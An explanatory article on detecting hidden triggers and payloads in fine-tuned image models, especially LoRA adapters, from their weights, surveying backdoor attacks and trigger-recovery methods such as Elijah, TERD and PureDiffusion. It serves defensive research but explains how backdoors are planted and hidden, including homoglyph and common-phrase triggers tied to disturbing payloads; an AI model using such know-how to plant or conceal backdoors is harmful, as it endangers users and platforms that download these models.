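# Detecting hidden triggers and payloads in fine-tuned image models from their weights

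## Fine-tuned image models, triggers and payloads

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Companies and research groups train large base models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and publish their weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can then fine-tune a base model by training it further on a small set of pictures until it draws a particular face, product or painting style, and share the result online.

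A fine-tuned image model can carry a backdoor, a behaviour that its maker trained into it and that appears only when the prompt contains a certain string, called the trigger. The model then generates content the maker chose, called the payload. It otherwise works as described, so a user who never types the trigger has no reason to suspect anything. Researchers have begun to look for backdoors in the weights, which contain them even if no one ever uses the trigger.

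### How a prompt becomes a picture

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder, a separate neural network, converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder takes the surrounding words into account, so the same token gets a somewhat different vector in every prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which many experiments in this field use, has one text encoder, and its successor SDXL has two (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*).

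The picture itself starts as random noise, and a second network removes the noise step by step. In Stable Diffusion this image network is a U-Net, a design that takes its name from its shape; FLUX uses a transformer instead. To train it, developers take a clean image x₀ and mix in a known amount of random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the step t increases, so images at late steps are nearly all noise. The network predicts ε from the noisy image, the step number and the text vectors, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step, over anywhere from a few dozen to a thousand steps. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation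 by working on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands at the end. Compressing each side by a factor of 8 turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid.

Text enters the image network through layers of cross-attention. Each of these layers has three weight matrices of interest. W_Q turns every position in the unfinished picture into a query; W_K and W_V turn every text vector into a key and a value. The layer then computes

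Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key. In words: the layer compares each position's query with the key of each token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the position a mixture of the values in those proportions. With the prompt "a red car by a lake", a patch of the picture that is turning into water will tend to put most of its weight on "lake". *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the image.

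The keys and values come from the text alone, while the queries come from the unfinished picture and so change at every step. This matters for detection because anyone who holds the weights can compute how fine-tuning has altered the key and value of any token without generating an image.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning changes some of the network's weight matrices. If W₀ is a matrix in the base model and W the same matrix afterwards, the weight change is ΔW = W − W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry and produces a file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, first for language models. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the change:

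ΔW = BA, so that an input x now yields W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A has r rows of length d_in and B has r columns of length d_out. The adapter's rank, r, is small. B starts at zero, so the product BA also starts at zero and everything in it afterwards comes from fine-tuning.

In the widest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the value matrix has 768 inputs and 1,280 outputs, so it holds 983,040 numbers. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) found that rank 16 was the most common among the public adapters it surveyed. At that rank, A holds 16 × 768 = 12,288 numbers and B holds 1,280 × 16 = 20,480, for a total of 32,768, a thirtieth of the number in the full matrix.

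An adapter for an image model often takes up only a few megabytes. Its owner can load it beside the base model, swap it for another in moments, or add BA permanently to the weights. The storage savings are largest for big models. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred versions would need about 354 gigabytes with LoRA and 35 terabytes without it. Hugging Face's documentation page *LoRA* attributes the method's popularity for diffusion models to its efficiency and effectiveness. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints that Hugging Face examined in June 2026 were LoRA-based.

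An inspector can get ΔW directly from an adapter file. For a complete fine-tuned model, the inspector has to know which base model it came from and subtract that model's weights.

### What a backdoor consists of

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, evaluates a backdoored model on two properties. The model should perform about as well as the original on clean inputs (utility) and produce the payload on inputs that contain the trigger (specificity). Some backdoors respond to a pattern in the starting noise instead of text, and these need different detection methods. A text trigger may be an unusual string such as "sks", which almost never occurs in ordinary prompts, or a plain descriptive word.

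Image models allow a wider range of payloads than image classifiers, in which a backdoor can do little more than force a wrong label. Lin and colleagues distinguish the first five kinds below, and the hidden subject comes from Africa and colleagues.

| Payload | What a triggered prompt produces |
|---|---|
| Fixed image | One particular picture, whatever else the prompt contains |
| Image patch | The expected picture with a set pattern placed in it or laid over it |
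| Added object | The expected picture plus an object nobody asked for |
| Swapped object | A cat, say, where the prompt asks for a dog |
| Added style | The expected scene in a different manner, such as Picasso's |
| Hidden subject | A kind of person or thing that the adapter does not otherwise show |

These payloads differ in how easily a person would notice them. A fixed image is obvious once it has appeared twice. A change of style leaves the scene intact, and a viewer could put it down to chance. A picture showing a hidden subject may not look wrong. In experiments by Africa and colleagues, for example, the hidden content was faces of a certain apparent age.

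Many honest adapters also tie a subject to a special word, called an activation word, which the maker announces on the download page so that users can generate the subject. An activation word and a hidden trigger can look much the same in the weights, since the adapter responds strongly to both. They differ mainly in whether the maker has disclosed the word, which can't be determined from the weights.

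A backdoor can sit in the text encoder, the image network, or both. If it sits in the text encoder, the trigger changes the vectors that the encoder produces, and an unmodified image network draws from the altered vectors. If it sits in the image network, the text vectors are the same as the base model's, but the altered layers respond to them differently. Liu and Zhang tested adapters of all three types, built from published attacks. Rickrolling alters only the text encoder, VillanDiffusion and PoisonLoRA alter only the image network, and MasqLoRA alters both. Someone who examines only the cross-attention matrices will see ΔW = 0 when the whole backdoor is in the text encoder, and so will miss it. Africa and colleagues, whose method examines the image network, list adapters that change only the text encoder as an open problem for it.

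### What the defender has to work with

The defender is typically a platform that hosts adapters or a cautious user about to load one. Liu and Zhang assume that the defender has the adapter's weights, the base model, the tokenizer and a collection of adapters believed to be harmless. The defender does not know the trigger, the payload or the type of attack, and has no labelled examples of backdoored adapters. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderator in much the same position, who can also generate as many images as the budget allows but has no training data or reference images.

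Neither pair of assumptions relies on what the uploader says about the model. Platforms today mainly review descriptions, tags, trigger words and sample images, all of which the uploader writes or picks. When people share adapters privately, there may be no description at all.

The natural alternative to inspecting a model's weights is to generate test images, but these may all be innocuous if the prompts don't include the trigger. Testing this way is also sometimes illegal. Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, are concerned with adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, where making even a test image could be a crime. They therefore worked only with harmless stand-ins, and their method uses only the weights.

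Many existing defences are prompt-level detectors, which check whether a prompt contains a trigger. They can protect a running service, but they cannot detect anything until someone submits a triggered prompt. A model-level detector checks the adapter itself before it is used.

### Three separate questions

Papers on detection often use the same terms for quite different results, so it helps to separate three questions: whether there is a backdoor, what the trigger is, and what the payload is.

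Some detectors only determine whether a model has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger or the payload. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each language-model adapter to 20 summary numbers, which a simple classifier uses to label the adapter benign or poisoned. Liu and Zhang also look for the trigger, and return a ranked list of tokens for the defender to try. Africa and colleagues look for the payload, inferring from the weights what kind of subject an adapter learned without knowing which words trigger it. Qiu and colleagues also look for the payload, but they do so by searching for a carrier prompt, which is any prompt that makes the adapter show what it was trained to generate, whether or not it contains the trigger.

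Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others. A defender who has the trigger can usually learn the payload by entering the trigger as a prompt and looking at the resulting images, except where viewing them is illegal. Finding the trigger from the payload is harder, because a defender may know what an adapter can draw without knowing which string its creator chose to produce it.

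### Reading a matrix by its directions

Most of the weight-based methods rely on singular value decomposition, a standard way of taking a matrix apart. It writes ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v (the right singular vector), an output direction u (the left singular vector) and a strength σ (the singular value). The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. All the directions have length one, and the v's are at right angles to each other, as are the u's. Each piece multiplies the component of an input x along v by σ and adds that multiple of u to the output. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 pieces in each matrix.

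The size of the adapter's response to x follows at once, and Qiu and colleagues build their search on it:

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀx)² + σ₂²(v₂ᵀx)² + …

Suppose an adapter's matrix has two pieces, with strengths 5 and 1. An input of length one produces a response of length 5 if it points along v₁ and a response of length 1 if it points along v₂. The adapter has no effect on an input at right angles to both.

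Africa and colleagues explain the left and right sides using the simplest case, an adapter that has learned just one thing. Its weight change is ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w. The vector a is the cue that determines when the change takes effect, w is what the change adds, and γ sets the strength. The leading right direction is a and the leading left direction is w, so in a cross-attention layer we would look for a trigger on the right side and a payload on the left. Multiplying the whole adapter by a constant changes the singular values but not the directions.

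Both the left and right directions need further analysis to interpret. The right direction is a point in the space of text vectors, so finding the word it corresponds to means comparing it with the vectors of actual tokens or prompts. The left direction lies inside the image network, and identifying it as "a bird" or "a face" requires a classifier trained on adapters with known subjects. Real adapters also learn more than one thing. If an adapter contains both an advertised subject and a backdoor, the leading direction may represent the subject, while the backdoor appears in a lower-ranked direction or is spread across several.

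### How researchers score a detector

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags. A detector that flags 90 of 100 backdoored adapters and 5 of 100 clean ones has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The items are prompts for a prompt-level detector, so its rates are not comparable with those of a detector that judges adapters.

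Both rates depend on where the researchers set the alarm threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three backdoored adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the backdoored adapter scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. To check their method, Africa and colleagues shuffled their adapters' labels at random, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. With more than two classes, they compute an AUROC for each class against all the rest and average the results, and guessing still gives 0.5.

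In trigger search, Hit@k is the share of cases in which a true trigger token is among the top k candidates. If a method ranks the true token first for six adapters out of ten, between second and fifth for three more, and fortieth for the last, its Hit@1 is 60% and its Hit@5 is 90%. Liu and Zhang count a hit when any one token of a longer trigger is among the top k, so even with a high Hit@5, the defender may have only a fragment of the trigger and still need to work out the rest.

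## Rare-token triggers and style-phrase triggers

How easily a defender can find a trigger depends a good deal on its wording. Rare-token triggers, such as "sks", are at one end, and style-phrase triggers, which use descriptive words such as "cool" or "high-quality", are at the other. Many triggers researchers have tested fall in between.

### How the tokenizer splits a trigger

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP's tokenizer uses lower-cased byte pair encoding, according to *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022). It converts text to lower case, so "SKS" and "sks" give the same tokens, and then builds each word from its characters by merging pairs that often occur together. A common word usually becomes one token, while an unfamiliar string is split into several.

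A short rare string may have its own entry in the vocabulary. The tokenizer splits a longer one, such as "mignneko", into pieces that may be common even though the whole string is not. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem for a harmless purpose in *DreamBooth*, a widely used method for teaching an image model a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five pictures. The subject needs a name that means as little as possible to the model beforehand. Ruiz and colleagues warn against random strings like "xxy5syt00", because the tokenizer may split them into single letters, which already have strong associations for the model. They instead chose rare vocabulary entries and found that names of one to three tokens worked well.

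Tokenizers mostly split style phrases into whole words, which makes a search result easier to read but not necessarily easier to interpret. A defender who finds a fragment of "mignneko" at the top of a list can see that something is missing, but one who finds "cool" can't tell whether it is the whole trigger or only part of it.

Look-alike characters are a special case. The Latin o (U+006F), the Cyrillic о (U+043E) and the Greek ο (U+03BF) look the same on a screen but have different codes. If someone replaces the o in "boat" with the Cyrillic letter, a person reading the prompt won't notice, but the word no longer matches its usual vocabulary entry and the tokenizer has to assemble it from other pieces.

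### Accidental activation

Ordinary prompts almost never contain "sks", so a backdoor with that trigger can go unnoticed through years of normal use. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) tested "sks" and "mignneko" as triggers, but also "fedora" and "cat". Plenty of people would type "cat" in an ordinary prompt and could set off the backdoor by accident.

Suppose, for illustration, that a style phrase occurs in one prompt in a thousand and a rare string in one in ten million. A tester who tries 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 63% chance of using the phrase at least once, but only a 0.01% chance of using the rare string.

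An attacker's choice of trigger probably depends on who is supposed to see the payload. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to show advertisements, propaganda or extremist material to people who download an adapter. Accidental activation helps such an attacker, and Lyu and colleagues speculate that attackers will prefer common words over obscure symbols. It does not help someone who wants to pass a hidden capability to a few insiders. Africa and colleagues built test adapters for this second situation, which showed a hidden subject only for "sks person". Nobody has good evidence on which kind of attacker is more common.

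Rarity also depends on the language of the prompt. A Cyrillic о is very unusual in English but is one of the most common letters in Russian. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a service could scan prompts for non-Latin characters, though they expect this to miss emojis and acronyms, which also work as triggers. Such a scan would also flag every prompt written in Russian or Greek.

Counting how often the exact trigger string occurs tends to underestimate accidental activation, because related words can also set off the backdoor. Liu and Zhang found that most of the fragments and neighbouring tokens their method ranked highly could produce the payload. They give "fashion" and "fashionable" as an example of two words that may both trigger it.

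### Overlap in meaning

The base model has learned something about the many near-synonyms of a word like "cool", which makes it harder to give the word a new meaning. Ruiz and colleagues found that existing English words such as "unique" and "special" made poor names for a subject because the model first had to separate them from their original meanings.

Lyu and colleagues met the same obstacle and call it semantic conflict. The text vectors for "a car" and "a cool car" are close together, yet a backdoored adapter has to produce a car for the first prompt and, say, a cat for the second. With standard LoRA training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, only 5.4% of triggered images showed the payload. Their attack, MasqLoRA, raised this to 99.8%. The 99.8% figure is an average over three payloads (a cat, a dog and a plane), with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judging 5,000 triggered images for each.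 Overlap in meaning therefore makes a style-phrase backdoor harder to create, but defenders can't rely on it for protection.

A trigger made of common words may still leave a trace. Lyu and colleagues measured the similarity between "car" and "cool car" in the base model, then again with an adapter loaded. The similarity stayed close to the base model's with a harmless adapter but collapsed at the word "cool" with the backdoored one, in both the text encoder and the image network. They suggest that auditors check common words around an adapter's advertised subject for such drops. So far they have demonstrated this only on a trigger they already knew, without a false positive rate, and the check works only if the auditor tries the right pair.

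Rare tokens have fewer related terms, but some still carry meaning. For example, the SKS is a Soviet rifle. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) drops the "sks" identifier because it "conveys undesirable semantics", and uses natural-language captions by default.

### Why a trigger word proves nothing by itself

An adapter that responds far more strongly to "sks" than to any other token could have a backdoor, but it could also have been trained with DreamBooth. A user who has trained a model on their dog types "a sks dog" to get that particular dog, while "a dog" should still give dogs in general.

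Rare-token identifiers are still widely used. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) describes the identifier as a rarely used token reserved for the new subject. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same reason as Ruiz and colleagues for choosing rare tokens over random characters. The token "sks" seems to have become popular partly by accident. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the DreamBooth team released no code, so it was unclear how they defined rarity. The earliest public implementation used "sks", and Hugging Face's version did the same. Rare trigger words like this appear in about one in eight of the public adapters for which Africa and colleagues had detailed training records.

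Finding an ordinary word is no more conclusive. A harmless adapter trained on plain captions may respond strongly to the words in those captions. Struppek and colleagues also used their backdoor technique protectively, to make a text encoder treat words associated with nudity as if they were blank, so the "trigger" is an everyday word and the "payload" is the absence of explicit content.

An inspector therefore has to find out what the word does. A word missing from the download page deserves a closer look, but the maker may have forgotten to list it. A declared activation word can also make a hidden trigger in the same adapter harder to spot. Liu and Zhang adapted their scanner to screen prompts and found it weaker against MasqLoRA than against most other attacks, mainly because the harmless prompts contained activation words that also produced strong responses.

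### Style as trigger and style as payload

The literature uses "style" in several senses. In a style-phrase trigger, it describes the words in the prompt. It can also describe the payload. In one of Struppek and colleagues' experiments, the trigger is a rare character, a Cyrillic а, rather than a style phrase, and it turns the picture black and white but leaves the scene unchanged.

"Style" can also refer to the adapter's advertised purpose. The "style" version of MasqLoRA hides its backdoor in an adapter for an artistic style such as oil painting or pixel art. The trigger is the phrase "high-quality", placed before the name of the style. The payload is nudity, violence, horror, gore, deformity or self-harm, rather than a style or a change in quality. Unless we know the trigger, we therefore may not be able to tell whether a result for "style backdoors" applies to style-phrase triggers.

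The "high-quality" trigger is less reliable than "cool car". Lyu and colleagues report success rates between 75.1% and 88.1% across six artistic styles and six kinds of payload. At 75.1%, a tester who typed the correct phrase would still get an image without the payload about one time in four. If the images are independent, three attempts would all miss about 1.5% of the time. Many users combine adapters, which makes the trigger less reliable. The average success rate fell from 81.4% with one backdoored style adapter to 65.5% with four loaded together.

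### Published test cases

The table below arranges some well-known test cases roughly from rare to common. Two come from BadT2I (2023) and EvilEdit (2024), attacks that Liu and Zhang also used to test their prompt screening. The last column is a judgement based on the wording, since the frequencies of these strings in real prompts are not known.

| Trigger | Payload | Source of the test case | In ordinary English prompts |
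|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic о in place of the Latin letter | Rick Astley instead of boats on a lake | Struppek and colleagues | Almost never |
| "sks person" | Faces of a particular apparent age | Africa and colleagues | Almost never |
| "mignneko" | One fixed image | Chou and colleagues | Almost never |
| "I like this photo." | A patch placed in the image | BadT2I | Rarely |
| "beautiful cat" | A zebra instead of a cat | EvilEdit | Sometimes |
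| "cool car" | A cat, dog or plane instead of a car | Lyu and colleagues | Sometimes |
| "high-quality" with a style name | Nudity, violence or other disturbing content | Lyu and colleagues | Often |

The trigger "I like this photo." contains only common words, but few people would put it in a prompt because it comments on a picture instead of describing one. A search for unusual combinations of words might therefore find it where a search for unusual tokens would not. The trigger "beautiful cat" also depends on a combination of words, but a user could easily type it.

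A model can contain more than one trigger, so a defender who finds one should keep looking. Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors into a single text encoder, each triggered by a different character, and the encoder's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell only slightly.

Some triggers are grammatical or semantic patterns with no fixed string at all.

### The one-direction model

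The simple model that Africa and colleagues use for an adapter that has learned one thing, ΔW = γ w aᵀ, also explains why the wording of a trigger affects how well a defender can recover it. With a as the cue (the trigger side), w as what the change adds (the payload side) and γ as the strength, the size of the response to an input x is

‖ΔWx‖ = |γ| · ‖w‖ · |aᵀx|

Only aᵀx, the overlap between the input x and the cue a, varies from word to word. Any word that overlaps with the cue shifts the output along the same line w, by an amount that depends on the overlap. Someone who chooses a different trigger changes a but can leave w unchanged.

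Africa and colleagues explain why a should resemble the trigger by analysing a single layer during training. Each training example changes the weights by a product of two vectors, one for the desired change in the output and one for the input. If the output changes largely share the direction w, the total is approximately w multiplied by a weighted sum of the inputs, and that sum is a. Liu and Zhang make a similar argument about triggers, treating a token's vector in a prompt as a constant part plus a part that varies with the surrounding words. Over many examples, the constant part accumulates and the variations tend to cancel out.

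If the same rare token occurs in all the relevant examples, a should therefore point in nearly the same direction as that token's vector. If a phrase occurs in all of them, a should be closer to a blend of its words' vectors. The approximation is probably better for rare tokens. A word like "cool" means different things beside "car" and "water", so its vector may vary more with context.

LoRA can also make the exact trigger difficult to recover, even when the payload direction is clear. Africa and colleagues show that at the start of training, the small random matrix A distorts the trigger side of the weight change but leaves the payload side intact.

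### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a and all word vectors have length one, and that the strength |γ| · ‖w‖ equals 1. The response to a word is then the size of its overlap with a.

In the first adapter, the trigger is "sks" and a points exactly along its vector, so the response to "sks" is 1.0. An unrelated word whose vector has a cosine of 0.1 with a gets a response of 0.1, a tenth of the trigger's.

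In the second adapter the trigger is the phrase "misty vintage". Call the two word vectors p and q, and suppose they are at right angles. If both words contribute equally, the cue is

a = (p + q) / √2

The response to "misty" alone is aᵀp = 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the response to "vintage" alone is the same. If "foggy" has a cosine of 0.9 with "misty" and 0 with "vintage", its response is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64.

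| Trigger | Word tested | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "sks" | "sks" | 1.00 |
| "sks" | Unrelated word | 0.10 |
| "misty vintage" | "misty" | 0.71 |
| "misty vintage" | "vintage" | 0.71 |
| "misty vintage" | "foggy" | 0.64 |

The true word scores only 0.07 higher than its synonym, and a small change in the assumptions reverses the order. If "foggy" also has a cosine of 0.2 with "vintage", its response becomes (0.9 + 0.2)/√2, or 0.78, and it outranks both words of the real trigger. Each word's response also shrinks as the phrase gets longer, falling to 0.5 for four words at right angles to each other.

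### What this predicts for trigger recovery

If the trigger is a rare token with its own vocabulary entry, a search through single tokens should rank it first by a clear margin, even with moderate noise. If the trigger is a style phrase, the search should return a group of related words whose order means little, so a defender should test several of them before drawing any conclusion about the exact trigger.

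In tests of two related attacks, Liu and Zhang ranked a true trigger token first in every adapter with a secret keyword and in 82.5% of those with a common keyword. This suggests that secret keywords are easier to identify, though the comparison is imperfect. Neighbouring words often produce the payload too, so a defender may be able to confirm a backdoor without identifying the exact trigger word.

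One of their triggers, the string "pass=9071", is surely rare in ordinary prompts, but in tests on two newer image models, high scores spread across more than 900 neighbouring tokens instead of forming a sharp peak. A likely reason is that the tokenizer breaks the string into pieces that resemble many other tokens. If so, a sharp peak depends on having a distinctive token, which a rare string may not provide.

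A search through single words also underestimates the full strength of a phrase. In the invented example, no word scores above 0.71 unless it is a synonym that overlaps with both halves of the phrase. The text encoder may blend the two meanings in "misty vintage" into one vector that points along a, which would give a response of 1.0. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but each half of the phrase already scores well alone, so a defender could test only the 380 ordered pairs of the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

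## Reconstructing triggers hidden in the input noise with Elijah and its successors

The first methods for recovering an unknown trigger from a diffusion model, published between 2023 and 2025, dealt with triggers that are patterns rather than text strings. When someone adds the pattern, such as a grey square or a stop sign, to the starting noise, the model generates the payload, usually one fixed image. Anyone who wants to produce the payload must therefore control the starting noise, which image software normally generates automatically. Most models in these experiments take no prompt and generate small pictures like those in their training data.

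Researchers call the search for such a pattern trigger inversion because it works backwards from the model to the input that sets off the backdoor. They first used it on image classifiers, where a defender can try each label as the suspected payload. Image generators have no labels to try, so *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) uses a different signal to search for the trigger.

### How Elijah works

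The clue comes from the way these backdoors arise. An and colleagues studied three attacks, BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. In all of them, the network learns to remove the trigger pattern gradually during denoising, along with the noise. An and colleagues assume that at every step t, the triggered images differ on average from clean ones by a multiple of the trigger τ:

mean(triggered x_t) − mean(clean x_t) = λ_t · τ

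λ_t depends on the step but not on the particular noise. It equals 1 at the start, because the triggered input is ordinary noise plus τ. Denoising changes the size of the shift but preserves its direction.

The network predicts noise, which normally averages out to zero. If we average the network's predictions over many triggered inputs, only the shift should remain. A candidate trigger is therefore good if it makes the following loss small:

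Loss(τ) = ‖ E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ ‖

M is the network, T is the first denoising step, and E is the average over random noise ε. For example, if the trigger adds 1 to every pixel in a small square and λ is 0.5, the average prediction should be 0.5 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. An and colleagues tried values of λ between 0 and 1 on some of their models and kept 0.5 because it gave the best detection results. They start from a random pattern and use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every pixel a little to lower the loss.

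The search returns a pattern even for a clean model, so a second stage checks whether the model has a backdoor. An and colleagues add the pattern to fresh noise, generate 16 images and compute two numbers. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images. Despite its name, it is low when the images are alike, as they should be if the pattern keeps producing the same payload. The total variance loss measures how noisy the images are. A clean model was not trained on noise with this shift and tends to turn it into poor, noisy images, whereas a payload is usually a clear image.

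With both clean and backdoored models, the defender can train a classifier on these two numbers. An and colleagues always tested the classifier on an attack absent from its training data. A defender with only clean models can instead set a threshold on either number that flags 5% of those models.

An and colleagues evaluated detection using 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The classifier labeled every model correctly in five of the seven combinations of attack and model type, and 98.36% of models in the other two, which both involved the TrojDiff attack. Thresholding the uniformity score gave accuracies of 92% to 100%, and thresholding the total variance loss gave 96% to 100%. These accuracies are weak evidence about false alarms because they combine clean and backdoored models, and only a fifth of the clean models were in the test set.

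### Replacing the guessed scale

Later teams got much worse results from Elijah. In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Elijah's classifier on a narrower set of examples, with a single trigger and payload from BadDiffusion. The average of its accuracy on clean models and its accuracy on backdoored models was 76% for BadDiffusion, 50% for TrojDiff and 33% for VillanDiffusion, where guessing would give 50%. They blame the fixed value of 0.5, since the three attacks shift the network's output by different amounts.

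Their solution removes the unknown scale from the calculation. Take two noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, and combine each with the same candidate pattern r to get inputs x₁ and x₂. The network's error on each input is its prediction minus the true noise. If r is the trigger, both errors should contain the same multiple of r, which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

Loss(r) = ‖ [M(x₁) − ε₁] − [M(x₂) − ε₂] ‖ − c‖r‖

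The last term, with a small constant c, rewards larger patterns. Without it, the search could settle on a pattern of zeros, which adds nothing to the noise. The method first roughly estimates the pattern, using random noise in place of the unknown payload image. It then generates a likely payload from that estimate and uses the payload to refine the pattern.

Mo and colleagues base the decision on the pattern instead of the generated images. For a clean model, the search should find a pattern near zero, so they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the pattern moves the noise from its normal distribution. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence at each position is r²/2, where r is the pattern's value there. A trigger covering the whole image raises the average divergence across positions, while a small patch raises the variance. This test correctly classified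 all 100 clean and 120 backdoored models. The search took 11 to 24 minutes per model, less than 1% of the time it takes to train one.

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, calculate the scale instead of removing it. For BadDiffusion they derive

λ_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

where α_t describes how much of the image survives step t alone and ᾱ_t is the product of these values up to step t. The formula does not contain the trigger, so a defender who knows the noise schedule can compute λ_t in advance. At the first denoising step in their experiments, α_t is 0.98 and ᾱ_t is almost zero, which gives λ_t ≈ 0.50. Elijah's value was therefore about right for this attack. Mo and colleagues put it at 1, but their own formula is equivalent and also gives 0.50 with this schedule.

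Knowing the scale at every step lets a defender check a candidate trigger at several steps instead of one. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) uses the first 50 denoising steps and adds a second loss for denoising consistency. Like TERD's loss, this loss compares two noise samples that carry the same pattern. If the pattern is a working trigger, both samples should move towards the same picture.

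They flag a model if either of two tests is positive. The first compares images generated with and without the recovered pattern, and is positive if the average distance between images is at least five times as large without it. The second is TERD's test of the pattern itself. When a backdoor had three payloads, the image test caught only 52% of backdoored models, but the pattern test caught 97%. When the trigger resembled ordinary noise, the image test caught 97% and the pattern test 24%. Together, the tests caught at least 97% in both cases.

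Truong and Le compared the three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, using the attacks' standard triggers and a harder set of their own, which included warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table gives the true positive rate for the standard triggers, then for the harder ones.

| Method | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 89%, 25% | 43%, 16% | 12%, 8% |
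| TERD | 96%, 12% | 93%, 65% | 89%, 6% |
| PureDiffusion | 100%, 93% | 100%, 98% | 100%, 76% |

PureDiffusion's false positive rate on the difficult set was zero for two attacks and about 4% for VillanDiffusion. TERD had a perfect score in its own paper, but in this comparison it missed most of the difficult triggers in two of the three attacks. PureDiffusion might also do worse on triggers chosen by another team. Each team that ran one of these comparisons found its own method best, and this comparison used mainly CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

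### Searching for repetitive output

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about shifts and searches directly for a pattern that makes the model's images more alike. It converts each generated image into a vector with an existing image encoder, then maximises the average cosine similarity between these vectors.

A clean model can also have patterns that make its output repetitive. Jiang and colleagues call these natural triggers and found that they typically produce a plain colour or meaningless noise. They therefore add a penalty for images whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is extremely low or high. Without this penalty, detection accuracy fell from 97–100% to 51–75%, depending on the attack.

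The method flags a model as backdoored if the largest cluster of images whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9 contains at least half of the images. This test needs no training examples. Across 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, average accuracy was at least 97% for every type of attack and model. The method also handled payloads that were a whole class of pictures, such as horses, although the triggers it recovered produced the right class only 71% to 73% of the time.

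### A working trigger and the true trigger

Jiang and colleagues checked whether each recovered pattern actually produced the payload, and found that some of Elijah's correct verdicts were based on patterns that didn't. For one group of VillanDiffusion models trained on faces, Elijah classified every model correctly, but its patterns produced the payload 0% of the time. This is possible because the classifier only needs the images from clean and backdoored models to differ in some way. In such cases, a defender gets a correct verdict but no image of the payload to confirm it.

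A pattern can also work without resembling the original trigger. An and colleagues noticed that their recovered triggers usually differed from the true ones, but they did not consider this a problem for detection. In 2024, Truong and Le tested a model whose trigger was a 14-pixel stop sign and whose payload was a picture of a hat. The true trigger and PureDiffusion's reconstruction both succeeded 87.5% of the time, though the distance between them was 38.8. Elijah's reconstruction was about as far from the true trigger, at 39.7, but worked only 50% of the time, which suggests that distance is a poor predictor of whether a pattern works.

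Some reconstructed triggers work better than the original. For one warning sign, the true trigger succeeded 62.5% of the time and PureDiffusion's version 100%. All the success rates in this experiment are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests only 16 images per trigger, so small differences mean little. The 2025 paper reports that reconstructions outperformed the true trigger in nearly half of its test cases. Training makes the network respond to the chosen pattern but doesn't guarantee that this pattern gets the strongest response, and gradient descent can find a better one nearby or quite far away.

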